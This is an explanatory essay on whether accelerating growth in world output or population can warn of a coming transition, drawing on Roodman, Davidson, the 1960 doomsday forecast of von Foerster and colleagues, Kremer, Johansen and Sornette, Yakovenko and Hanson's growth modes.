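# Can a change in the growth rate warn of a coming transition in human history?

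## Growth rates, transitions and what would count as a warning

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the value of what people produce. For most of history it was too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime, but between 2000 and 2019 the world economy doubled. The usual account explains this change by two episodes, the adoption of farming, which began roughly ten thousand years ago, and the industrial revolution of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Each was a growth transition, a lasting change from one typical growth rate of the world economy to a much higher (or much lower) one. Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that hardly anyone foresaw either of them. This history raises the questions of whether there could be a third transition and whether growth figures would show signs of it beforehand.

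Artificial intelligence is the main reason people ask this question now. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), examined whether machines that can replace human workers might push world economic growth above 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. He calls this explosive growth and judged it plausible this century but far from certain. One argument for expecting a warning is that growth would have to pass through 5% and 10% before reaching 30%, and somebody would notice. Whether this argument holds depends on a few definitions and on several assumptions that are easy to confuse.

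### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. In the series Roodman compiled, measured in 1990 dollars, GWP rose from $71.6 trillion in 2018 to $73.6 trillion in 2019, a growth rate of 2.9%.

Small percentages are hard to feel, so it helps to turn them into doubling times, the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate. Dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good approximation. At 3% a year output doubles in about 23 years, so a person who lives to seventy sees the economy grow roughly eightfold. At 0.1% a year it doubles in about 700 years, and the same person sees it grow by 7%, which a couple of bad harvests would hide. (The rule slips at high rates. At 30% it gives 2.3 years, and the true figure is 2.6.)

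Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and every doubling takes the same amount of time. When the percentage rate rises over time, growth is superexponential, or faster than exponential. Here are two imaginary economies that both start at 100.

| Year | Steady economy: output | Growth per year | Accelerating economy: output | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.7% | 100 | 1.25% |
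| 20 | 141 | 1.7% | 133 | 1.7% |
| 40 | 200 | 1.7% | 200 | 2.5% |
| 60 | 283 | 1.7% | 400 | 5% |
| 70 | 336 | 1.7% | 800 | 10% |
| 75 | 367 | 1.7% | 1,600 | 20% |

For the first forty years, the accelerating economy is never ahead, and the gap between the two never exceeds about 6%. Someone who saw only those decades, with ordinary measurement error, would struggle to tell them apart. After that, the accelerating economy doubles in 20 years, then 10, then 5. The table can't go past year 80 because it shows hyperbolic growth, a kind of accelerating growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Superexponential growth doesn't have to reach infinity. For example, an economy that grows by 1% a year in one century, 2% in the next and 3% in the one after is also accelerating, but it stays finite throughout.

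Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his plain-language companion to the technical paper, gives a toy example of why an economy's growth might accelerate. Take one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Twice the workers, machines and skills make twice the output, and twice the technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. The next generation therefore has four times as much to reinvest. Each input triples, from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth speeds up even though people reinvest the same share of output, because technology multiplies the yield of the other inputs and a bigger economy can pay for more technology.

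### The record in outline

For the distant past, Roodman multiplies estimates of population by estimates of income per head. His figure for 10,000 BCE is $1.6 billion, based on 4 million people at $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Maddison estimated incomes for only a few early dates, and between them Roodman assumes that income per head moved with population. The older part of the series therefore mostly reflects population, and its margin of error is about 100% at the earliest dates.

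Simple averages between his data points give this picture:

| Period | GWP at start and end (billions of 1990 dollars) | Average growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1.6 to 2.0 | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
| 5000–4000 BCE | 2.0 to 2.9 | 0.035% | 2,000 years |
| 4000 BCE–1 CE | 2.9 to 78 | 0.08% | 840 years |
| 1–1000 | 78 to 120 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
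| 1000–1100 | 120 to 164 | 0.31% | 220 years |
| 1100–1400 | 164 to 190 | 0.05% | 1,400 years |
| 1400–1500 | 190 to 274 | 0.37% | 190 years |
| 1500–1700 | 274 to 397 | 0.19% | 370 years |
| 1700–1820 | 397 to 741 | 0.52% | 130 years |
| 1820–1870 | 741 to 1,128 | 0.84% | 80 years |
| 1870–1913 | 1,128 to 2,767 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 2,767 to 5,318 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–1970 | 5,318 to 13,751 | 4.9% | 15 years |
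| 1970–2019 | 13,751 to 73,640 | 3.5% | 20 years |

Davidson, working from the same data, finds that growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The rise from 0.03% to 0.3% therefore took more than six thousand years, and the rise from 0.3% to 3% took about five hundred. What Davidson calls a naive extrapolation would put 30% growth a few decades away. The averages in the table already reach 0.3% in the eleventh century and reach 3% only after 1950. The dates thus depend considerably on how one averages, but the intervals shrink either way.

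The estimates do not show a steady rise in growth. Growth in the eleventh century was seven times its average over the previous thousand years, but there was almost none in the three centuries that followed. An observer in 1100 with perfect accounts of the whole world might well have concluded that a new age had begun. The eleventh-century figure depends on interpolated incomes, so historical conclusions should not rest on it, but it illustrates the kind of temporary rise that any warning based on growth rates would have to allow for.

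World growth has been slower since 1970 than it was in the two decades before. In the United States, which economists use as a proxy for the technological frontier, output per head has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years with no sign of speeding up. Davidson gives this steady trend as much prominence as the ten-thousand-year acceleration. He would put more weight on the steady trend for near-term forecasts, because its data are newer and better, and increasing weight on the long acceleration for more distant ones. A warning, however, has to be based on one particular series, and the two series imply different baselines for normal growth.

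### Leading indicators, lead time and false alarms

Recession forecasters call an indicator leading if it changes before the event it is used to predict, coincident if it changes along with the event, and lagging if it changes afterwards. *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators* (Gyomai and Guidetti, 2012), the method guide for the monthly indicators of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classifies candidate series by comparing the timing of their peaks and troughs with those of the economy. A series is leading if it typically turns more than two months before the economy, and lagging if it typically turns two months or more after it. The OECD aims for combined indicators that lead by six to nine months on average, with little variation from case to case.

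By this standard the growth argument is a little odd, because the growth rate of gross world product is used as a leading indicator of gross world product itself. It is a coincident indicator by construction, so it can give warning only if the part of the transition that matters comes well after the part that first shows up in the figures.

Lead time is the time between when someone can recognise a signal and the event it warns of. The OECD measures leads from turning point to turning point, which is sensible for comparing series after the fact. But nobody can recognise a peak until the series has been falling for a while, so the lead a decision-maker can use is shorter than the one measured between turning points.

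A false alarm is a signal with no transition after it. Gyomai and Guidetti call these extra cycles and count them against an indicator, along with missed cycles. They also require an economic reason why a series should lead, even if it has led in the past. That rule matters far more for growth transitions than for recessions, because there have been so few transitions that almost any pattern will fit them all. A recession forecaster can check an indicator against many past cycles, while anyone who studies growth transitions has only farming and industry, and perhaps a few smaller episodes if the definition is generous.

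How much warning is enough depends on who must act on it and what they must do. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements, argues for judging indicators by how well they suit the policymaker's decision, including how early a signal must come and how stable it must then be. Even for banking crises, which are well studied, the best indicator depends on how much notice is needed. Of the measures tested, the credit-to-GDP gap, which is how far lending has risen above its usual ratio to output, did best at longer horizons. Closer to a crisis, the debt service ratio, which is the share of income spent on repaying debt, did better.

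### A warning or a first stage

A barometer falls before a storm, while the first drops of rain are already part of it. Either may be a reason to go indoors. How much notice the barometer gives depends on how long before the storm the pressure falls. The raindrops can give no more notice than the time the storm takes to build, and none if it arrives all at once.

Economic statistics routinely treat the early stage of a change as a leading indicator of it, mostly without harm. One of the OECD's categories of leading indicator is called "early stage" and includes new orders and construction approvals. An order for a machine is the first step in making it, yet it leads output by months because machines take months to make. This becomes a problem when nobody knows how long the remaining steps will take.

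Suppose that growth accelerates smoothly forever, with the growth rate rising by a tenth every decade. People living with 3% growth would regard 1% as stagnation and 10% as alarming, and people living with 10% growth would see slower and faster rates in the same way. Everyone could see the growth rate rising, but the rise would not warn of a transition, because none would follow. One could still forecast when growth will reach a chosen rate, such as 30%, and that may be well worth doing. But the forecast would be only as good as the assumption that the curve continues.

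In the opposite case, the growth rate stays flat for centuries and then rises tenfold within a few years. The growth rate gives no advance warning of this transition, because its first rise is the transition itself. Any warning would have to come from something other than total output.

So growth can act as a warning in the full sense only in worlds between these two, where either growth creeps up before it jumps or the jump is slow enough for its first years to warn of the rest. The industrial revolution seems to have been slow enough. Average growth rose from about 0.5% a year in 1700–1820 to over 2% in 1870–1913, so someone who had understood the figures for 1820 would have had half a century's warning. The next transition might not be as gradual.

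Roodman fits a smooth curve to the whole series, on which the farming and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle ripples". Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, instead describes the same history as a succession of long periods, each with its own typical growth rate. Which description fits better is still disputed, for example in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, and the answer determines what kind of warning we could hope for.

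### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case for watching growth rests on these claims:

1. A transition leaves a trace in measurable growth.
2. The trace appears before the transition is far advanced.
3. Observers can tell the trace from noise in time.
4. The trace seldom appears when no transition follows.
5. Once observers have recognised the trace, there is still time to act.

All five have to hold. Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't need infinities, a correct theory of why growth accelerates, or AI as the cause.

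Although transitions are defined by changes in growth, a transition may show up in a series that nobody is watching. In Roodman's figures, world output rose about 75-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1000 CE, while income per head rose only from $400 to $453. Farming increased the population but barely raised incomes. (The early incomes are partly assumed, but few historians would expect a very different picture.) Anyone looking for a transition in living standards would have missed it. A future transition could likewise begin in activities that national accounts measure badly.

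Waiting longer makes it easier to tell a change in the average growth rate from a run of good years, but by then the transition is further along. *Growth Accelerations*, which studies individual countries, counts a surge only if the country sustains it for at least eight years. This rule is sensible, but it means nobody can confirm a surge until eight years after it begins.

That study found more than 80 such surges since the 1950s, so false alarms may not be rare. Surges that followed external shocks tended to fade. de Haan (2024) draws the same distinction in theoretical terms. A transient shock may raise a country's output for a time before it drops back to its old path, while a change such as better policy may move it to a permanently higher one. The two can look identical early on. The same problem arises with world growth, which was nearly three times as fast in 1950–1970 as in 1913–1950.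 That increase was real and lasted twenty years, but an observer in 1970 who read it as the start of another great acceleration would have been wrong, at least for the next half-century.

The accelerating economy in the first table illustrates how much time a warning might leave to act. If its statisticians become suspicious when growth reaches 5%, in year 60, and wait for ten more years of data before committing to a conclusion, growth will have reached 10%. That leaves six or seven years before growth passes 30% for them to persuade a government and for the government to act.

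## Faster-than-exponential growth as a sign, and the forecast for November 2026

The accelerating economy that doubled in 40 years, then in 20, then in 10, follows a formula that three members of an electrical engineering department in Illinois fitted to two thousand years of world population in 1960. They calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, though they knew that it wouldn't. People still fit accelerating curves to history, now often to gross world product, and use them to predict a date. The 1960 population forecast is old enough to check.

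### How hyperbolic growth works

Call the growing quantity y, and suppose that it increases at the rate

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where s is a constant. Dividing by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B. If B is 0, the rate is s whatever the level, which is exponential growth. If B is above 0, the rate rises as y rises. B is the scale effect, and it measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. With B = 1, an economy twice as big grows twice as fast. With B = 0.5 it grows about 1.4 times as fast.

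To solve the equation, gather the y terms on one side, so that y^(−1−B) dy = s dt, and integrate. The result is

y^(−B) = B·s·(tc − t)

or, turned round,

y = [B·s·(tc − t)]^(−1/B)

In the first form, one divided by a power of the level y falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singular date, tc, when y becomes infinite. This date depends on s and on the starting level, so two economies with the same formula but different starting sizes have different singular dates.

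Putting the solution back into s·y^B makes s cancel:

growth rate = 1/(B·(tc − t))

So anyone who knows B and today's growth rate can work out how much time is left. With B = 1, growth of 2% a year means fifty years to the singular date, and 5% means twenty. (These rates compound continuously, which makes little difference until they get large.)

On the straight line, the time left is proportional to y^(−B), so it shrinks to 2^(−B) of its previous value each time y doubles. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. The next doubling uses up a share 1 − 2^(−B) of the time left, so the time left equals the next doubling time divided by (1 − 2^(−B)). With B = 1, the time left is twice the next doubling time.

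| B | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time left, in coming doubling times | Years for growth to rise from 3% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84% | 6.3 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 3.4 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 30 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.3 | 15 |

The last column is the lead time for someone who recognises the curve at 3% and cares about 30%. It depends entirely on B, which nobody can observe directly and which has to come from fitting a curve to the past. (Roodman's model of gross world product adds random shocks to this same formula.)

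Growth can also accelerate without becoming infinite at any date, as when the growth rate rises by one percentage point a century. Over a few doublings, ordinary data can make such a curve hard to tell from a hyperbola. Evidence that growth is accelerating therefore doesn't by itself show that it is heading for infinity in a particular year.

### The forecast of 1960

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) assumed that the growth rate of the human population rises with a power of its size, and they estimated that power from the data. They argued that humans can communicate and form coalitions, until the whole species plays something like a two-person game against nature. More people might then make the coalition stronger. Ecologists usually assume instead that crowding slows growth, because more animals compete for the same food. This gives the logistic curve, which rises and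 then levels off at a ceiling, and it describes fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well.

The authors found 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and then left out any that seemed to be copies of others. A least-squares fit gave

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

with a typical error of about 7%. In the notation above, B is 1/0.99, or 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the number of people. The margin on the singular date was plus or minus 5.5 years. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and the choice of the 13th was a joke: it was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out.

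The forecast held only if population kept growing as it had for two millennia, which von Foerster and his co-authors wanted people to prevent. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold the average family to a little over two children. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) told readers that von Foerster did not really believe population would become infinite and was using the idea to draw attention to the trouble facing any accelerating population. He and his co-authors also teased the pessimists of the day, who expected famine. They argued that food production had kept up with population for a hundred generations, so our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death."

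The paper claims that Charlemagne, given the equation and the population evidence of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If that were right, the trend would have given remarkably early warning of its own end, more than a thousand years ahead. But the paper doesn't show the calculation, and the exercise assumes that Charlemagne already had the right formula, when finding it is most of the difficulty.

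They also ran the curve backwards for fun. It gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago, which is not unreasonable, but it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, some eight times the age of the universe as astronomers then estimated it. A curve that closely fits two thousand years of data can be badly wrong outside that period.

The paper drew many replies. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two batches of letters in *Science* and a rejoinder from 1962 about the difference between "projections" and "forecasts". Demographers forecast population from births and deaths, usually by age group and region, and the paper's single curve for the whole species left all of that out. The formula is also most obviously impossible in what it implies about births. The population on the curve always doubles in about half the time left until November 2026, so since roughly May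 2025 it has been doubling in less time than a pregnancy takes.

Those who expected growth to level off also had a poor record. According to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, Pearl and others had predicted a series of limits on the human population, and it exceeded every one. In 1960, a hyperbola described past growth better than a curve that levels off.

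### What happened to the forecast

In early October 2026, five weeks before the forecast date, the equation gives about 1.7 trillion people, or some 32,000 for every square mile of land. The actual population is a little over 8 billion.

We can learn more from how the forecast failed than from the fact that it failed. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) gives the years in which the population passed each billion, and Yakovenko gives 8.06 billion for 2023. The actual populations shown below for 1994, 2000 and 2025 are estimates based on those points.

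| Year | Equation of 1960 (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual compared with equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% above |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 14% above |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 7% above |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 | about level |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 11% below |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 91% below |

In September 1987 *Science* published Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", a fair title on these figures. Even in 2000 the forecast's miss was not decisive. Moving the singular date to the late end of the forecast's margin of error gives about 5.7 billion for that year, and the actual population was higher. Only after 2000 did the gap become too large for such an adjustment to close.

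The growth rate had started to fall much earlier. Johansen and Sornette date its peak to 1970, at 2.1% a year, and later estimates tend to put it in the 1960s. The next table compares average growth between the milestones with the growth given by the equation. It also shows the singular date calculated from each period alone, assuming B = 1, which means that one divided by the population falls by the same amount each year. Between 1927 and 1960 the population rose from 2 to 3 billion, so the inverse fell from 1/2 to 1/3, a drop of 1/6 in 33 years. At that rate, the remaining 1/3 would take 66 years to fall to zero, which gives a singular date of 2026.

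| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth in the equation | Singular date from this period alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927–1960 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2026 |
| 1960–1974 | 2.1% | 1.7% | 2016 |
| 1974–1987 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 2039 |
| 1987–1999 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 2059 |
| 1999–2023 | 1.2% | 8.1% | 2093 |

An observer in 1974 would have moved doomsday ten years earlier, just as the acceleration was ending. By 1987 the date had receded by more than two decades. These shifts are a useful test of whether growth is hyperbolic. On a true hyperbola with B = 1, the calculated date stays the same. Under exponential growth it recedes by one year every year, and if the growth rate is falling it recedes faster, as it has since the 1970s.

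The population level took longer to show the change because it is the accumulated result of all past growth. Fast growth up to the early 1970s had pushed the population above the curve, and slower growth took about twenty years to bring it back. In 1987 the population was still ahead of schedule, but its lead had halved since 1974, so being ahead was a poor guide to how growth was changing.

The drawback of watching growth rates is that they are noisy. An error of 1% in each of two population counts ten years apart can shift the growth rate by 0.2 percentage points a year, half as much as the rate fell from 1960–1974 to 1974–1987. World population growth also dipped sharply around 1960, during China's famine, and then recovered. Someone relying on annual rates might have announced the end of the acceleration several years too soon.

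### More people, more ideas, more people

The 1960 paper had a curve and a loose story about coalitions. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied an economic mechanism by combining two ideas. The first is that technology is nonrival, meaning that one person's use of a better plough design doesn't stop anyone else from using it. If each person has some small chance of inventing something and everyone can use the result, a bigger population makes faster progress. The second idea, from Malthus, is that the level of technology limits the size of the population. Whenever people can grow more food, their numbers rise until income per head is back where it was.

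A simple version shows how these produce a hyperbola. Let output be A·N^a, where A is technology, N is population and a is below 1 because land is fixed. Income per head is then A·N^(a−1). If population always adjusts to hold this at subsistence, N^(1−a) must rise in proportion to A, and so

growth rate of N = (growth rate of A) / (1 − a)

Now suppose that technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. Population then grows at a percentage rate proportional to its own level, which is the hyperbolic formula with B = 1. The assumption about technology is the shaky one. Twice as many inventors may well have twice as many ideas, but each idea must also keep raising productivity by the same percentage. If good ideas get harder to find, B is less than 1.

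Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back to one million BCE and found support for it. DeLong (1998), who reproduces part of the series, summarises the result by saying that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population until 1950. His figures also show how rough the proportionality is. The last column of the table divides each period's growth rate by its typical population (the geometric mean of start and end), which would give a constant value if the proportionality were exact.

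| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BCE | 4 to 50 | 0.03% | 1.99% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 1.33% |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 0.21% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 0.28% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% | 0.38% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% | 0.55% |
| 1850–1900 | 1,200 to 1,800 | 0.81% | 0.55% |
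| 1900–1950 | 1,800 to 2,500 | 0.66% | 0.31% |

Growth and population broadly rise together, but the relationship isn't steady. Growth in the first millennium was only about a third of what it had been in the millennium before, even though there were more than twice as many people. The oldest figures are little better than informed guesses, and Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* disputes how much they can prove.

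Comparing isolated societies provides evidence that doesn't depend on knowing the world's population in 5000 BCE. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa, and ideas could no longer travel between them. If people produce ideas, the larger populations should have advanced faster over the following ten thousand years, and Kremer found that they did, in both technology and population growth. However, there are only a few such regions, and they differed in much besides population. Eurasia, for example, had wheat and horses.

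On this account, knowledge was growing even during the long centuries when living standards barely moved. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*, an essay on Kremer, describes this growth as slow and haphazard, with take-off soon to follow. People alive at the time could have detected the growth only from a count of the world's population.

### Why the loop weakened

The loop works only if extra output turns into extra people. Population can grow only so fast, because women can bear only so many children and children take years to grow up. Once technology improved faster than population could follow, income per head began to rise and stayed up.

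People then got richer and had fewer children, which Malthus's model does not allow for. In this demographic transition, death rates fall first, population surges, and birth rates eventually fall too. According to *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, war, poverty and disease seem not to have checked the rise in global population at all, and only a widening decline in fertility has begun to slow it.

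Davidson treats this as the main reason why the long acceleration gave way to steady growth. More output no longer led to more people, so it no longer led to more ideas in the old way. Machines multiplied what each worker could make, but they didn't produce new ideas. Rich countries made up some of the difference by sending a larger share of their people into research, but that share can't rise indefinitely. Davidson is interested in AI for the same reason. If software could do the work of researchers, extra output could once again produce extra researchers, much faster than population growth ever did.

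The broken link was visible before 1960 in the birth rates of individual countries. French birth rates had been falling since around 1800 and those of much of western Europe since the late nineteenth century, while the world total went on accelerating because death rates were falling elsewhere. Johansen and Sornette defend the use of world totals by analogy with materials under stress, where the sum of the small cracking noises predicts failure better than close study of any single crack. For population, the total hid the most useful information. A warning system based on the loop would have tracked how many children people had as they grew richer, and decades before the growth rate peaked it would have shown signs that population would stop following the hyperbola.

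### A singular date as a change of regime

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the date at which a fitted curve does so must mean something else, if it means anything. Johansen and Sornette, two physicists, propose that it marks an approaching change of regime, as in a phase transition, where a measured quantity rises sharply as a material nears its critical temperature. They argue that population and world output had both grown faster than exponentially for most of recorded history, and that both trends gave the same critical time, 2052 plus or minus 10 years. Near that time, friction and the finite size of the system would round off the peak. They thought the fall in population growth after 1970 fit this account and suggested that humanity had already entered the transition.

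This is a more sensible interpretation than infinity, and population growth did change character. But it makes the forecast hard to refute, because both continued acceleration and an end to acceleration would count in its favour. The timing is also loose. Growth peaked about 80 years before the critical date, a gap that the paper describes as only 4% of the two thousand years studied but that is also a human lifetime. Nor can anyone infer the direction of the change from the critical date. Two thousand years of accelerating population growth came before a slowdown, so anyone who had read the acceleration as a sign of a jump to still faster growth would have been right that a transition was coming but wrong about its direction.

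The dates depend heavily on how the curve is fitted. Johansen and Sornette say that a direct fit is degenerate, meaning that many combinations of date and exponent match the data almost equally well. They first fixed the singular date at 2030, 2040 or 2050 and measured the exponent for each, with results that correspond to B of about 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. Later dates fitted recent decades better and early centuries worse. When they let the date vary, the best fit for population was 2078, with B near 0.5. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* suggests trying a date around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17, which also looks reasonable to the eye.

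So the 1960 paper's margin of 5.5 years was far too narrow. It included only the uncertainty in the date from scatter in the estimates, on the assumption that the curve had the right form. In any extrapolation of this kind, the larger risk is that the form is wrong.

Johansen and Sornette fitted their power law to the logarithm of world output, partly to reduce the effect of inflation, and did the same with stock market indices. If the logarithm approaches infinity along a hyperbola, output itself rises far more steeply than any hyperbola. The curves for population and output are therefore of different kinds, so getting the same critical date from both is weaker confirmation than it seems.

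To narrow the date down, the paper turns to log-periodic oscillations. These are waves around the main trend that get shorter as the singular date approaches. In the formula, the trend (tc − t)^β acquires a companion term,

(tc − t)^β · cos(ω·ln(tc − t))

so the waves are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the time left. If each is half as long as the last, the peaks come, say, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years before the end. Physicists find such patterns in some models of rupture and turbulence. As a forecasting device they are attractive because three peaks are enough to locate the singular date.

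A small error in the date of one peak can move the singular date a long way. Suppose the peaks fall in years 0, 200 and 300. The gaps are 200 and 100 years, so if each gap is half the one before, the remaining gaps add up to 100 years and the singular date is year 400. If the third peak really came in year 320, the second gap is 120 years, each gap is 60% of the one before, and the singular date is year 500. The 20-year error moves the singular date by a century, and historians can't date the high points of medieval world population to within 20 years.

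The waves also add at least three adjustable numbers (their size, spacing and starting point) to a curve that already had four. Johansen and Sornette concede that this extra freedom is bound to improve the fit. They hope that the wobbles are genuine, not noise. But the wobbles in the population record have well-known causes, such as the Black Death, and it is hard to see why the timing of a plague should be related to the date of a singularity centuries later. A convincing test would fit the waves to data up to some date and check whether they predict the next wave.

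### The date moves to 2030

Yakovenko, also a physicist, revisited the problem using population data up to 2023. He plots one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line, so any departure is easy to see. The plot is nearly straight from about 1800 to 2000, and if extended, that line would reach zero in 2030, within the original forecast's margin of error around 2026. After 2000 the points bend away from the line.

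He finds that population followed a different curve before 1700. It grew at a steady exponential rate until about 3000 BCE, multiplying by 2.7 every 2,800 years, and then accelerated slowly on a path whose singular date was the year 3130. The two curves cross around 1693, when the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled. If the older path had continued, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today. *Global population* uses another method and also finds breaks in growth since the last ice age, including one at the fall of the Roman Empire.

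If Yakovenko is right, the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I is wrong, because their data would have led them to a date around 3130, eleven centuries after 2026. More importantly, the hyperbola that growth followed before the industrial revolution gave no warning of it. Growth was accelerating, but far too slowly to signal the transition, and the important change was a switch to a different curve. The early data come from modern reconstructions with wide margins of error, so the exact date of the switch and the figure of 3130 are unreliable. But the difference between the slopes before and after 1700 is large enough that it would remain even if the data were considerably off.

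Yakovenko attributes the switch to fossil fuels. Between 1700 and 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population, which fits his explanation that fuel allowed the population to grow and a larger population burned more fuel. But because both rose sharply over those three centuries, they would be closely related under many other explanations too, including Kremer's.

For the future he replaces the infinity with a rounded peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The 2030 date comes partly from the way he rounds the curve. His formula can only push the inverse population above the straight line, so the line has to pass under all the data, which forces an early date. The physicist Sergei Kapitza rounded off the same hyperbola differently in 1996 and got a population that levels out instead of falling. Kapitza expected the yearly increase to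 peak around 2007, then revised the date to 2000 after the peak had passed.

Yakovenko's version can also be tested soon. His formula implies growth of about 0.65% in 2023, 0.4% in 2026 and zero in 2030, but world population was growing at about 0.9% a year in 2023. The United Nations' medium scenario, which is based on births and deaths as the demographers of 1960 recommended, puts the population peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko acknowledges that the peak may come a decade or two later than his formula implies.

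## A fast-growing sector inside a slow-growing economy

If population did switch to a new curve around 1700, as Yakovenko argues, any warning would have had to come from the beginnings of the new curve. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, suggested looking for a small part of the old economy that is already growing as fast as the whole economy will grow later. At that stage, the part is still too small to noticeably affect world output.

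### Growth modes

Hanson calls a long period with one typical growth rate a growth mode. He wrote *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* in 1998 and revised it several times in 2000. His numbers changed between versions, and the fitted values here come from the revision of 3 May 2000.

For that revision, Hanson took DeLong's estimates of world output, replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, and ended up with 54 data points covering two million years. He then tried adding exponentials together. Four of them fitted well, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. His average error was 1.8%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. (Four exponentials also have more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman complains that hardly anyone, Hanson included,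 measures quality of fit systematically.)

Three of the four terms looked like hunting, farming and industry, but Hanson couldn't say what the 58-year term was. It seemed to be there only because the industrial revolution was slower than a plain sum allows. So he replaced the sum with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode's output, y is the new mode's output, and the power a sets how abruptly the new mode replaces the old one. The growth rate of the total is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with a weight of y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new mode. If a is 1, the total is x + y, and the weight is the new mode's share of output. The weight shifts faster when a is higher and slowly when a is near zero.

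Hanson reads a high value as a sign that the modes are substitutes, as farming and hunting were when they competed for the same land and labour. A low value means they complement each other, as when better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology then improved farming.

The CES fit with three modes gave the values below. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how long the new mode's weight takes to rise from 10% to 90%. This time is 4.4 divided by the product of *a* and the gap between the two growth rates.

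| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Began to dominate | Power a | Time to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BCE | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.076% | 4856 BCE | 2.4 | 2,400 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11% | 2020 | 0.094 | 430 years |

The industrial takeover is shorter in years than the farming one, but Hanson calls it the gradual one because industry grows so fast that its takeover spans many more doublings. Farming took over within three of its own doubling times, while industry needs nearly seventy.

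Hal Finney, a computer scientist on the same mailing list as Hanson, objected that a doubling time of 6.3 years is faster than anything the world economy has done, and that 2020 is a peculiar start date for industry. Hanson (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, replied that the world was still in the middle of the transition, when growth is only half its final rate. On that account, growth should have been about 5.5% a year by 2020 and rising towards 11%, but in 2019 it was 2.9%. Hanson's data show slightly faster growth than Roodman's because DeLong multiplied output per head by an extra factor of four since 1800 to allow for new kinds of goods. DeLong called this adjustment somewhat arbitrary, and it adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year over the two centuries. Finney doubted that industry could sustain a 6.3-year doubling time, and so far he looks right.

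### Small, but already fast

In these curves, each mode grows at its own constant rate from the beginning, including the long time when it is too small to notice. Hanson infers that a new mode might be found in small quantities well before it affects total growth, and that it would be recognized by its growth rate. So he tried to identify the industrial mode by looking for things that were already doubling every 6 to 15 years before the economy as a whole was.

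His best candidate was science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, a time when world output took around a century to double. He took the count from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price and said that the match only weakly suggests a link.

In the four-exponential fit, the 15-year mode made up about 0.3% of world output in 1750, 2% in 1800, 11% in 1850 and nearly half in 1903. A statistician who knew what to count in 1750 might therefore have had about 150 years' notice of the transition.

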